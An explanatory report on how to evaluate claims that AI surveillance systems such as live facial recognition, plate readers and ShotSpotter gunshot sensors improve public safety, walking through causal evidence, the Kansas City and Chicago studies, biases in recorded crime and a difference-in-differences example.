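# Evaluating claims that AI monitoring systems improve public safety

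## What AI monitoring systems do and how they might prevent harm

An AI monitoring system combines sensors, usually cameras or microphones, with software that detects or identifies people and events in a place, or predicts events there. The software then prompts a person or another machine to respond. Police forces, city governments and private firms buy these systems, usually with the stated aim of improving public safety by reducing thefts, shootings, injuries or deaths.

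The claim that AI monitoring systems improve public safety is a claim about cause and effect. A plate reader can read every plate correctly, and a face-matching camera can find every wanted person who walks past it, without reducing crime in the town. Crime also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cameras. Evaluating the claim therefore requires an explanation of how the system could reduce harm and a way to estimate what would have happened without it.

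### The main systems

Video analytics software searches footage from ordinary cameras for whatever an operator specifies, such as a person inside a fence at night or a red pickup truck. It may not require new cameras. The technology news site 404 Media reported that Fusus, a platform from the police supplier Axon, adds recognition of objects, people and vehicles to cameras that residents and businesses already own, and brings their feeds together in one place for the police.

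Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people whom the police or the courts want to find. POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology, describes the steps. Software finds a face in the camera image, turns its features into a numerical template, and scores how similar that template is to those on the watchlist. Some police systems disregard any score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong alerts but misses more people. When a score passes the threshold, officers near the camera get an alert and decide what to do; otherwise, the system deletes the image. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) includes a deployment on 19 December 2025, when the force ran cameras in the city centre for about five hours with a watchlist of 9,290 people. The cameras registered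 21,818 faces and the software produced 14 alerts. Officers confirmed all 14 as correct and made six arrests.

A license plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, checks the plate against lists of wanted vehicles and stores the record with its time and place. Older readers were mounted on patrol cars. Newer ones are fixed, solar-powered cameras that police departments rent by subscription and that each cover one road continuously, according to criminologists writing in the magazine City Journal. Police can use the stored records from a network of fixed readers to reconstruct where a car has been over days or weeks, according to Seets (2026) in *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran on the network of one company, Flock Safety,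 between December 2024 and October 2025.

Gunshot sensors are microphones on rooftops and poles. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone that picks up a bang a tenth of a second after another is about 34 metres further from the source. Software can use the arrival times at three or more microphones to work out where the bang came from. It also has to distinguish gunshots from fireworks. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter system, also employs reviewers to check alerts.

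SoundThinking sells both weapon scanners and patrol-planning software, and both appear in its *2025 Environmental, Social & Governance Report* (2026). Visitors walk through a weapon scanner at the entrance to a hospital or stadium. Its sensors typically measure how the metal a visitor carries disturbs a magnetic field, and software estimates whether the metal is a gun or another object, such as a laptop. Patrol-planning software uses past crime records, rather than its own cameras or microphones, to estimate where crime is most likely in the coming hours and suggest where to send officers.

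Drones and patrol robots carry sensors to the event. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Drone Debrief* describes "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone waits in a rooftop box, takes off when an emergency call comes in, flies a pre-programmed route to the address and streams video to officers on their way. A patrol robot is a wheeled or legged machine that carries cameras around a car park or shopping centre and alerts a guard when its software detects something unusual.

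### How an alert could lead to less harm

Piza (2026), in *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology*, says surveillance could plausibly reduce homicide in two ways, by deterring people or by getting them arrested. Coretta Phillips summarises nine mechanisms that the evaluation theorists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley proposed for closed-circuit television alone. Four routes to preventing harm are enough to cover the systems above: deterrence, the arrest and removal of offenders, faster interruption or medical aid, and solving cases afterwards.

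Evaluators need to know how a seller or a police chief expects a system to prevent harm, because each way of preventing it would produce a different pattern in the data. Tilley based evaluation on this principle in *Understanding Public Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, arguing that a researcher should state the mechanism (what it is about the measure that might cut crime), the context the mechanism needs to operate, and the pattern of outcomes that should follow if it does.

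Deterrence depends on what a potential offender believes. Someone who expects a camera to record a car theft, and the recording to lead to an arrest, may decide not to steal the car. If monitoring deters people in this way, harm should decrease where they know or assume that the system is present. The decrease should begin soon after the cameras are installed or the local paper reports on them, possibly before the police have arrested anyone. Planned offences such as car theft should decrease more than drunken fights, in which hardly anybody considers the risk of arrest. Rooftop microphones, which few people notice, should have little deterrent effect until people learn about them.

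The British government's main argument for facial recognition is that it helps police take offenders off the streets. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, credited it with helping police "take thousands of dangerous criminals off our streets". If a camera leads officers to a prolific burglar, the arrest prevents the burglaries that person would have committed next month, which may have been miles from the camera. A study that compared the streets around the camera with streets a mile away could therefore miss the benefit, since both would gain. The benefit should grow with each arrest, last about as long as custody does, and show in the types of offence that people on the watchlist tend to commit. It also depends on who is arrested. Arresting six active robbers prevents far more crime than arresting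 six people who missed a court date over an old fine.

An alert can also cut short an incident that has already begun, or bring help to someone who is hurt. Drones are promoted for their speed, and a former officer who set up the programme in Pearland, Texas, told the FAA that they arrive three to six minutes before officers. Faster responses should reduce the severity of incidents more than their frequency. If a city has 100 shootings a year, 20 of them fatal, and quicker ambulances save two of the victims who would have died, deaths fall by a tenth but the number of shootings stays the same. The effect should begin as soon as the system works, and appear only in the area that the sensors cover and at hours when somebody is free to respond. The alert must also arrive before the ordinary emergency call.

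Solving cases afterwards is the slowest of the four. When the City of Sacramento (2025) considered keeping its gunshot sensors, the argument before it was that officers who arrive late are much less likely to find suspects, witnesses and evidence. Stored plate records and video serve the same purpose days later. The first thing to change on this route is clearance, the police closing of a recorded crime, usually by arrest. Harm falls only later, once enough offenders are in prison or enough of the others have noticed that people get caught. Offences that leave a trace the sensors can pick up, such as a getaway car on a covered road, should show it most. If clearance does not rise, there is no reason to expect the later steps. (A solved case has value to the victim whether or not it prevents another crime, but that is a different claim from prevention.)

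Each route has several steps and can fail at any of them. City Journal lists the steps for recovering a stolen car: somebody has to enter the plate on the list, the car has to pass a working camera with its plate readable, and an officer has to be free to go after it. Most recovered cars are instead found by their owners, or found crashed or abandoned.

The predictions can also help check a claim. If car theft drops after a town installs plate readers, but burglaries committed on foot and assaults inside homes drop just as much, the readers are a poor explanation for any of the declines.

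### The basic terms of causal evidence

Suppose a town installed number plate readers at the entrances of ten car parks. Thieves stole 200 cars from these car parks in the year before installation and 150 in the year after.

The effect of the readers is the difference between those 150 thefts and the number that would have occurred in the same car parks in the same year without readers, not the drop of 50. Nobody can observe this second number, called the counterfactual, because the readers were there, so every evaluation has to estimate it.

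One way to estimate the system's effect is to use a comparison area, a similar place without the system. Suppose ten other car parks in the town had no readers, and thefts there fell from 200 to 180. If the first ten would have followed the same trend without readers, they would also have had 180 thefts. The estimated effect is then 30 fewer thefts, or 17% of 180, and thefts would have fallen by the other 20 anyway.

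Suppose that in the same spring the council put brighter lights in the ten car parks with readers and in none of the others. The lighting is a confounder, which is something other than the system that differs between the compared places or periods and also affects the outcome. The lights, the readers or both may account for the 30 thefts, and these figures cannot separate their effects.

Chance also affects the count. Thefts arrive irregularly, and the 150 could easily have been 140 or 160 with nothing different about the car parks. A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that expresses this uncertainty. Researchers compute a 95% interval by a method that would include the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. For the car parks, on the simplifying assumption that thefts happen independently, the interval runs from a fall of 38% to a rise of 12%. The figures are compatible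 with a large benefit and also with none. Researchers call a result statistically significant at the 5% level when the 95% interval excludes zero, and this one includes it. That does not show that the readers failed, because 150 thefts is a small number to learn from. With ten times as many thefts in every cell, the interval would run from a fall of 24% to a fall of 9%.

A randomised trial deals with confounders by choosing places at random. Before buying any readers, the town lists all twenty car parks and draws lots for the ten that will get them. Lighting, opening hours, the habits of local thieves and any factors nobody thought of then differ between the two groups only by chance, which the confidence interval accounts for. The council still has to treat both groups alike afterwards, because improving the lighting in only one group would confound the result again. Randomisation also doesn't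 fix a small sample, so a trial in these twenty car parks would still have produced an interval too wide to settle much.

### Closed-circuit television as the precedent

Evaluators have already dealt with similar claims about closed-circuit television (CCTV), which sends pictures from cameras to screens and recorders elsewhere. CCTV was supposed to deter offenders, help police catch them and supply evidence. Under a crime reduction programme it announced in 1998, the British government made £170 million available for 684 CCTV projects, or about £250,000 each.

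Gill and Spriggs (2005), in *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, studied 13 of those projects for the Home Office and recorded how towns came to choose cameras. Many projects had no clear objectives, partly because planners assumed CCTV was "a good thing". The available funding created pressure to bid, often without reliable information about where cameras would do most good, and some crime statistics were distorted to support the bids. When one town centre got cameras, neighbouring towns wanted them too. Because earlier schemes had claimed success, planners saw no need to consider alternatives. The evaluation came out seven years after the announcement, and its review of previous research found the evidence still inconclusive.

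Piza counts three systematic reviews since 2002, which pool the results of the more rigorous evaluations, and another 12 evaluations published after the latest review. Across those 12 evaluations, crime fell by a modest average of about 13%. No AI monitoring system has been tested as extensively.

The CCTV figure does not apply directly to AI systems. People watching conventional cameras can attend to only a few screens at a time, whereas software can process every feed and match faces and number plates to names. That could make the effect larger, or it could just produce more alerts than anyone can answer. The methods for evaluating CCTV still apply, because the mistakes that evaluators made and learned to avoid came from how crime figures behave and how towns choose sites, which have not changed.

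Flock Safety, which makes plate readers, dates only from 2017. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies now use its technology, by the company's count. Seets estimates that it has more than 100,000 cameras in service, while *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, a campaign site critical of the company, puts the number at 123,638. In Britain, the growth of live facial recognition is even more recent. Police in England and Wales deployed it 613 times between 2015 and September 2025, and 76% of those deployments were in 2024 and 2025, according to *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). The Home Office has since put £11 million into tripling the number of vans that carry the cameras.

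| System | Extent of use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| License plate readers, US | More than 130,000 on the streets, all makes (August 2026) | Anderson |
| Live facial recognition, England and Wales | 13 of 43 police forces (March 2026); 4.6 million faces scanned in 2024 | POST |
| Gunshot sensors (ShotSpotter) | 178 cities and 1,093 square miles; 200,876 alerts in 2025 | SoundThinking |
| Weapon scanners (SafePointe) | 281 lanes under contract (2025) | SoundThinking |
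| Video analytics (Fusus), US | Nearly 200,000 connected cameras (2024) | 404 Media |
| First-responder drones, US | More than 1,000 agencies with flight waivers (February 2026) | EFF |

These numbers measure different things, and some overstate actual use. A waiver permits an agency to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, but EFF notes that not every police department with one has started a programme. Adoption is also uneven. Piza puts the share of US police agencies with plate readers at 22%, against 43% for CCTV, and the National Policing Institute, a research organisation, judges that most small and mid-sized agencies are only beginning with AI. At least 100 American cities have switched off plate readers or cancelled contracts for them, by a campaign group's count that Anderson cites.

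In August 2026, Flock's license plate readers were already scanning roads in more than 6,000 American communities. That month, researchers writing in City Journal described their new working paper as the first evaluation they knew of for fixed plate-reader networks.

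## What to measure: alerts, arrests, recorded crime and harm

AI monitoring systems produce statistics from their first day, usually long before anyone evaluates them. The facial recognition cameras in Manchester city centre, for example, produced 14 correct alerts and six arrests in about five hours. Such figures can support four claims: that a system detects accurately, that it generates police activity, that it helps solve cases, and that it reduces harm. The first three can all be true of a system that does not reduce harm.

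Evaluators therefore separate outputs from outcomes. Outputs are what a system or its operators produce, such as alerts, matches, stops and arrests. Outcomes are the harms the buyer wants to reduce, such as thefts, shootings, injuries or deaths. People who disagree about a system are often judging it by different measures. In Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026), Daniel Lawrence, a researcher who has studied gunshot sensors extensively, says that residents may expect less gun crime, while police departments look for other benefits.

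### Why outputs do not establish less harm

Accuracy can mean the share of real events that a system detects, or the share of its alerts that are correct. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025), a review for the Manhattan Institute think tank, lists trials in which gunshot sensors detected from 70% of test shots in St Louis to over 99% in Charleston. These figures measure only how well the microphones and software work, and detecting a shot prevents no injury until somebody acts on it.

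Police activity is easy to count and to increase. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues fitted gunshot sensors at 17 police camera sites and compared those sites with 17 other camera sites. Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* that police responses to gunshot incidents near the sensors rose by more than 259% over eight months, but confirmed gun crimes did not rise significantly.

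Solved cases are closer to the goal of public safety, but solving more of them may not reduce crime. Suppose police in a town with 100 robberies a year solve 20 instead of 10. If each of the ten extra arrests jails someone who would have committed two more robberies the next year, the town will have 20 fewer. If the courts release the suspects within days, or other people take their place, it may still have 100.

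Outputs can also fall because a system works. A hospital weapon scanner would find no guns if it deterred every armed visitor, but it would also find none if it were broken.

### The chain from detection to harm

An alert can only change the result of an event if several things happen in order. The event has to fall within the system's coverage, the system has to detect it, a response has to arrive in time, and the response has to make a difference. The share of events that the system changes is the product of four probabilities, each of which applies only to events that got through the step before:

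share changed = covered × detected × answered in time × changed by the response

Suppose a city has 1,000 street robberies a year, and cameras cover the places where 40% of them (400) happen. The software detects 80% of those (320). Officers arrive in time for 10% of the detected robberies (32), and in half of these cases (16) their arrival stops the robbery or spares the victim an injury. The system therefore changes the outcome of 1.6% of the city's street robberies.

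Better software would help little here. Perfect detection would raise the number from 16 to 20, whereas getting officers there in time twice as often would raise it to 32. A seller who advertises 99% accuracy is describing detection, which is already the step that works best. An evaluation might also find no effect, because 16 robberies are 4% of the 400 in the covered area, and chance alone can easily move a yearly count of 400 by 10%.

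Data on gunshot sensors give real figures for some of these steps. Kansas City's sensors covered about 1% of the city's land but 16% of its fatal shootings, while Chicago's full network covered about 80% of fatal shootings. Type Investigations (2024), working with the newspaper South Side Weekly, reported that Chicago's system routinely missed shootings inside its coverage area. According to VerBruggen, the newspaper estimated that the system missed about 20% of outdoor gunshots, some of which may have come from silenced or small-calibre guns that the sensors cannot reliably hear.

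An alert is in time only if it brings help sooner than help would have come anyway. Durham, North Carolina, piloted SoundThinking's ShotSpotter sensors, and the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* counted 52 serious incidents in the covered area. The sensors produced alerts for 26 of these incidents. Residents reported 50 of the 52 to 911, so police could have learned of at most two from the sensors alone. For the other 50, the sensors could have helped only by alerting police earlier or giving a more exact location.

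This chain leaves out deterrence. A robber who sees a camera and goes home creates no event to detect, so cameras could prevent more than the 1.6%. Arrests can also prevent later crimes, which the calculation omits. Piza and colleagues think general deterrence is unlikely for gunshot sensors, but VerBruggen points out that local news often reports which neighbourhoods have them.

### The evaluation of ShotSpotter in Kansas City and Chicago

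Piza and colleagues followed the chain of outcomes further than most evaluators have, using over a decade of police data from both Kansas City and Chicago. The work began in 2019, when the Kansas City police were deciding whether to expand their system, according to Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime*. Kansas City had installed sensors over 3.5 square miles in September 2012 and never changed the area. Chicago started with three square miles that same month and expanded in stages to about 137 square miles between February 2017 and May 2018. By the end of 2019, the sensors had reported 11,517 gunfire incidents in Kansas City and 85,572 in Chicago, where the count starts in February 2017.

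The researchers measured the police response using location records from patrol cars. Kansas City officers answering an alert about shots fired stopped an average of 36 metres from the reported spot, against 55 metres when a resident had called 911. In Chicago the distances were 26 and 31 metres. The researchers also timed how long officers took to stop at the spot after first coming within 500 metres of it. In Kansas City this took 267 seconds for alerts and 391 for calls, and in Chicago it took 139 and 149 seconds. This measure includes the search at the end of the journey but leaves out most of the drive. The researchers report larger differences, in both directions, for actual shootings in Kansas City, but these are based on nine alerts for fatal shootings and 15 for non-fatal ones, which are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

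Gunshot alerts also send police out earlier. In Kansas City, they came a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call, according to Piza's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* in Vital City. *Gunshot detection technology time savings and spatial precision* (Piza, Hatten and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a pilot for the project, the locations given by the caller and the sensors were a median of 235 feet apart.

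To find out whether shootings fell, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without the sensors. Sensors are installed where gun violence is worst, so the rest of the city is a poor comparison without adjustment. The researchers divided Kansas City into 33,848 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, with 1,597 in the sensor area. They then used software to weight the other segments so that their weighted totals matched the sensor area's before installation on 18 characteristics, including arrests, poverty and the presence of CCTV. Over that period, the sensor area and the weighted comparison each had 84 fatal shootings and 2,973 calls about shots fired.

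The estimated effect on each measure is the total in the sensor area after installation minus the weighted total in the comparison streets over the same period. The researchers repeated the calculation 250 times, using other sets of streets in place of the sensor area, to see how large a difference chance could produce.

| Kansas City, after installation | Sensor area | Weighted comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
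|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic evidence collected | 476 | 365 | +30.4% | +7.4% to +59.1% |
| Guns recovered | 1,939 | 1,744 | +11.2% | −0.3% to +24.3% |
| Calls about shots fired | 5,665 | 7,286 | −22.2% | −29.2% to −14.1% |
| Fatal shootings | 107 | 108 | −1.2% | −25.5% to +31.1% |
| Non-fatal shootings | 389 | 395 | −1.4% | −24.2% to +15.0% |
| Gun assaults and robberies | 1,768 | 1,784 | −0.9% | −10.2% to +8.0% |

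Police collected more ballistic evidence, mostly shell casings, and probably more guns. The number of people shot was almost identical in the two sets of streets. These intervals are wide, however, and the data fit a fall of a fifth in fatal shootings as well as they fit no change. The last row needs extra caution because the published matching table gives 1,091 gun assaults and robberies in the sensor area before installation and only 460 in the comparison area. That may be a misprint, since the text describes the match as perfect.

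The Chicago results changed between versions. In their 2024 report, Piza and colleagues analysed ten phases of installation separately and then pooled them. They found that areas with sensors had, on average, 15.6 more fatal shootings, 77.5 more non-fatal shootings and 114 more gun assaults and robberies per phase. The sensors are unlikely to have caused these increases. Gun assaults and robberies rose significantly in eight of the ten phases, and this category excludes everyone who was shot, so many of these crimes will have involved no gunfire. More likely, violence in the comparison streets was already following a different trend, despite the matching.

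The same team then reanalysed Chicago by police district in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024), comparing districts that had sensors with districts that did not yet have them. They found no significant effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other gun crimes or calls about shots fired. They estimated that gun recoveries rose by 11%.

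How much this null result rules out depends on whether its figures are monthly or totals for the whole period after installation. The interval for fatal shootings runs from 0.7 fewer to 2.5 more per district. The paper presents its differences as totals, and VerBruggen, reading them that way, calls the estimate one of the more precise in the literature. But the interval looks too narrow for a total. The 14 covered areas had about 1,000 fatal shootings after installation, and with numbers that small, chance alone would move the average per area by more than four in either direction. The researchers worked with monthly counts, so the interval is probably monthly. A covered district had about three fatal shootings a month, which would make the range roughly a quarter fewer to four-fifths more. If so, the Chicago study found no sign of a benefit but could easily have missed a substantial one.

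To study clearance, the researchers compared individual shootings inside and outside sensor coverage, weighting those outside to resemble those inside in location, season, weather and other respects. An odds ratio of 1 means that cases in the two groups were equally likely to be cleared. Chicago's ratio was 0.98 for fatal shootings, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.24, and 1.09 for non-fatal ones, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.22. Kansas City's ratio for fatal shootings was 1.48, but with only 109 covered cases the interval ran from 0.87 to 2.54. In Chicago, the odds that police recovered a gun from a fatal shooting were 45% higher under coverage, but the odds of clearance were about the same.

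One possible reason, consistent with a later analysis, is that evidence helps only where somebody has time to use it. Piza, Connealy and colleagues (2025), in *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance*, found that sensors and CCTV, alone or together, did not affect the clearance of Chicago shootings. But police districts with a support centre, where staff watch the cameras and sensor alerts and pass information to officers and detectives, cleared more non-fatal shootings. The researchers included the centres only as a control variable, so the study did not test whether they caused the difference, but the finding is worth following up.

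Piza says in the Northeastern University article that "the software does what the vendor promises" but that shootings did not fall or become more likely to be solved. Some other cities had better results. VerBruggen cites an evaluation in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, that found 24% fewer assaults and homicides in the sensor area, and Connealy and colleagues cite one in Cincinnati that found 46% fewer aggravated assaults with a firearm. Studies in St Louis found no reduction in violent crime.

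*The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* (Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared Detroit neighbourhoods that got sensors in March 2021 with others that got them in October 2022. Violent crime fell by 6.5% and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%, but both results were significant only at the looser 10% level. Clearance rates did not change. Davis and colleagues attribute the fall in violent crime to the sensors. However, chance or some other difference between the neighbourhoods could account for both changes, since the rise in nonviolent crime was similarly strong and microphones should hardly affect it.

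### Whether faster aid saves lives

Faster aid could save lives without reducing the number of shootings, so a study that counted only shootings would miss the benefit.

The main evidence that gunshot sensors save lives comes from the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), which announced new data on fatality rates shortly before the city's contract for the sensors expired. An editorial in the Minnesota Star Tribune quoted the estimate that the fatality rate was four percentage points lower with the sensors, with a "3-in-4 chance" that they were saving about 85 lives a year. The remaining one-in-four chance that they were not is much more doubt than researchers normally accept. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, a reply to critics, repeats the figure of 85 lives but omits the odds.

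The Chicago district study does not refute the number. Spread over 12 districts, 85 deaths a year would be 0.6 per district per month, which is just inside the study's interval if that interval is monthly.

Police data that VerBruggen analysed allow a more direct check of the estimate. From January to 22 September 2024, Chicago officers gave aid to a gunshot victim in 160 cases that followed a sensor alert. In all but eight, someone had also called 911. That pace amounts to about 220 cases a year, so to save 85 lives, the sensors would have to rescue nearly two in five of those victims, almost always by bringing officers a little sooner than the 911 call would have. Officers reached sensor-only incidents in about 12 minutes and call-only incidents in about 14.5. The count leaves out victims whom paramedics treated without police help, and alerts may also have sped up some ambulances. Even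 so, 85 looks high. These records fit better with a handful of lives saved a year, an effect too small for either the Crime Lab's analysis or the district study to detect.

The fatality rate can fall without any lives being saved, because it also depends on how many nonfatal shootings are recorded. Suppose that 100 shooting victims are recorded and 20 of them die, a rate of 20%. If sensor alerts lead officers to 25 more people with light wounds who would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the rate falls to 16%, although the number of deaths is the same. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because most people with gunshot wounds go to hospital anyway, but a researcher would need to check this with hospital records.

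Individual cases are hard to judge too. VerBruggen describes a Durham shooting in which officers arrived within four minutes and stopped the victim's bleeding, and the victim survived. A 911 call had come 47 seconds after the first alert. Nobody can know whether the victim would have died without the 47-second head start.

The most relevant test of whether faster medical aid after sensor alerts saves lives comes from Camden, New Jersey, where Goldenberg and colleagues, as described by Piza and colleagues, examined 627 shootings. Police and ambulances arrived faster after alerts, and police drove the victim to hospital in 36% of those cases, compared with 4% of shootings reported through 911. Mortality did not differ significantly. Piza, in the Vital City article, concludes that faster aid had no impact on deaths, while VerBruggen says only that the researchers could not measure one. VerBruggen's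 reading is safer because the study could easily have missed a four-point difference in mortality. If the shootings had divided evenly between alerts and calls, and one victim in five had died, the margin of error on that difference would have been about six percentage points.

How a gunshot victim gets to hospital may matter as well as how soon help comes. *Temporal Trends in Mortality from Gunshot Wounds* (2026) used 15 years of American trauma records and found higher odds of death among patients who came by ambulance than among those who came by private car. This is an association, and ambulances may carry the people with worse wounds. But if the way victims travel is part of the cause, police who drive them straight to hospital, as they did in Camden, could save some whom a quicker ambulance would not.

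The officers who aid gunshot victims also have to respond to other emergencies. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) examines 911 response times as sensors spread across Chicago's police districts. A 2024 draft of the paper reports that dispatchers took 23% longer to send an officer to a call, that officers arrived 13% later, and that arrests became less likely. If some of those calls came from people who had been stabbed or were threatened by a violent partner, the delays could have led to deaths.

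Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, which allowed a test of the effect of removing them. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that response times then fell by 2.36 minutes in police beats that had lost sensors and by 1.10 minutes in beats that never had them. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) objected that the main comparison of response times used the six months before the shutdown and the six months after, and so compared summer with winter. The figures given here come from a version that adjusts for the seasons. They are consistent with Topper and Ferrazares's finding about the burden on officers, although the sensor beats are busier and their response times had more room to improve. The figures do not show whether more or fewer gunshot victims died.

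SoundThinking objects that none of this measures the system's core purpose, which is to detect gunfire when nobody calls 911 and to get help there faster. That fairly describes what the sensors add, but in Chicago only eight of the 160 cases of police aid fit that description.

### Recorded crime is not the same as crime

Most evaluations measure harm with police records, and a crime has to pass two steps to appear there. Somebody has to report it or an officer has to discover it, and the police then have to write it down as a crime. The recorded figure is therefore a product:

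recorded crimes = crimes that occur × share reported × share recorded

Monitoring can change all three. A camera operator who notices a fight may call the police when nobody on the street would have. Victims may be more willing to report a crime if they expect there to be footage. An officer who can see the assault on video has less reason to dismiss the incident as unconfirmed.

Suppose that 1,000 assaults take place in a town centre in a year. Victims and bystanders report 40% of them, and the police record 80% of the reports, which makes 320 recorded assaults. The town then installs cameras, which reduce assaults by 10%, to 900. But people now report 50% of assaults, and the police record 90% of the reports, which makes 405 recorded assaults. Recorded assaults have risen by 27% even though actual assaults have fallen. At the new reporting and recording rates, actual assaults would have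 had to fall by 29% to keep the recorded number level.

A comparison area cannot correct for a change in reporting that comes with the cameras themselves. If people in a similar town centre without cameras keep reporting 40% of assaults, subtracting that town's trend leaves the whole change in reporting in the cameras' estimated effect.

Something like this seems to have happened in the English city of Cambridge. A 2007 study there examined 30 cameras in the city centre and found that they had no effect on crime but led people to report more assaults, robberies and other violent crimes to the police, according to LCCSA's *CCTV schemes in city and town centres have little effect on crime* (2009), a news report on the website of a London solicitors' association. An evaluator with nothing but police records might have concluded that the cameras made the centre more violent. (More reporting can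 be a benefit in its own right, if victims get help as a result, but it is a different benefit from fewer assaults.)

Gunshot sensors inflate counts more directly, because every alert is a new report. During Durham's pilot, police received 1,447 notifications of gunfire in the sensor area, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024). In 57% of these cases, there was an alert but no 911 call. Police would have known of about 620 incidents without the sensors, so the sensors more than doubled the count with no increase in gunfire. In Detroit, gunshot-related calls for service rose by 322%.

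A city that judges its sensors by 911 calls can also mistake a drop in reporting for a drop in gunfire. In Kansas City, residents of the sensor area made 22% fewer calls about shots fired than the comparison predicted, although just as many people were shot. Gunfire that hit nobody may have declined, or residents may have stopped calling because they assumed the sensors had already told the police, which VerBruggen calls a "let ShotSpotter handle it" effect.

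### Other ways to count harm

Emergency calls come with a time and a place and are available within days, but they depend on people's willingness to call. In *The Impact of Police Shootings on Gun Violence and Civilian Cooperation*, Mikdash and Zaiour (2021) compared detections from ShotSpotter sensors with 911 calls in Minneapolis after police officers had shot someone nearby. Gun-related crime rose by 3% to 6% while reports of shots did not change, and they concluded that residents had become less likely to call. An evaluator can use sensor data to study questions like this, but not to show whether the sensors themselves reduce gunfire, because there are no sensor data from before they were installed.

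Hospital records are better for measuring serious violence, because a person with a gunshot or stab wound usually needs treatment whether or not anyone tells the police. They also show how severe the injury was, which matters for any claim about faster aid. *Firearm Acoustic Detection in Hartford, Connecticut* matched gunshot patients seen at the city's three trauma centres over two and a half years to sensor alerts by time and location. This made it possible to compare ambulance times, injury severity and length of stay for patients with and without an alert. Such matching requires cooperation between hospitals and police, and protection for patients' privacy. Hospitals often know only roughly where an injury happened. People who die at the scene may never appear in hospital records, so death records are also needed.

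Victim surveys ask a sample of people what crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported. If the survey also asks whether they told the police, it measures reporting separately from crime, as the Cambridge problem requires. But detecting a modest change in crime takes a large sample. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in a neighbourhood before the cameras are installed and another 1,000 a year later. If 50 people in the first survey and 40 in the second have been victims, that is a fall of 20%, but chance alone could produce a difference of almost 20 people either way. Surveys of residents also miss many of the visitors who make up much of a city centre's crowd at night, and victim surveys cannot count murders.

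When police records are the only data available, some offences are more reliable measures than others. Almost every known killing is recorded, with or without cameras, although a single neighbourhood usually has too few to analyse. Owners report most car thefts because insurers ask for a police report. Shoplifting and minor assaults are much less reliable measures because so many go unreported that a small change in reporting habits can outweigh a real change in crime.

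Harm-weighted indices give a stabbing more weight than a stolen bicycle, whereas a simple count treats them as equal. They multiply the number of offences of each type by a weight and add up the results. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, developed for England and Wales, takes its weights from sentencing guidelines, in days of imprisonment.

Suppose that theft from a car has a weight of 2 days and robbery a weight of 365. A district with 300 thefts and 20 robberies has an index of 600 + 7,300 = 7,900. A year after cameras are installed, it has 220 thefts and 24 robberies. The number of crimes has dropped by 24%, but the index has risen by 16%, to 440 + 8,760 = 9,200. Both figures matter for judging safety, as does the fact that the whole increase comes from four extra robberies, which could well be chance. Heavy weights on rare offences make an index volatile, and one murder in a small district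 can outweigh all the other crimes there.

The index also has the same faults as the records it is calculated from. If cameras make people more willing to report assaults and robberies, as they did in Cambridge, the extra reports fall in heavily weighted categories, and the index can rise faster than the crime count.

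## Comparing with last year is not enough

Even a good measure of harm only records what happened. To show that a system made a difference, police forces and cities usually compare the figure with the previous year's. The Jefferson County Sheriff's Office in Colorado responds on its website to the claim that plate readers have no effect on crime by citing a 20% fall in car theft in San Diego and a 41% fall in San Francisco, which each city's mayor credited to the readers.

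A before-and-after comparison measures a system's effect only if crime would otherwise have stayed at last year's level. Recorded crime in a town centre changes with the number of visitors, the weather, sentencing law, police staffing and the rules for recording offences. Comparing the same months of both years adjusts only for the seasons. The method also assumes that last year was typical, which is doubtful if officials chose the site because crime there was high.

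London's Metropolitan Police trialled fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon town centre, in south London. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same six months a year earlier. Judging whether the cameras caused the fall requires comparing it with the change in crime in a similar area without them.

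### The difference-in-differences calculation

Suppose that a town centre gets cameras and a similar one does not, and that police record these crimes:

| Recorded crimes | Year before | Year with cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre with cameras | 2,000 | 1,790 | −210 |
| Comparison centre | 2,000 | 1,880 | −120 |

The before-and-after comparison credits the cameras with 210 fewer crimes, a fall of 10.5%. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison centre from the change in the centre with cameras:

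effect = (−210) − (−120) = −90

The counterfactual is 1,880 crimes, so the cameras reduced crime by 90, or 4.8%. If crime in the comparison centre had instead fallen by 300, the same calculation would give 90 more crimes with the cameras than without them.

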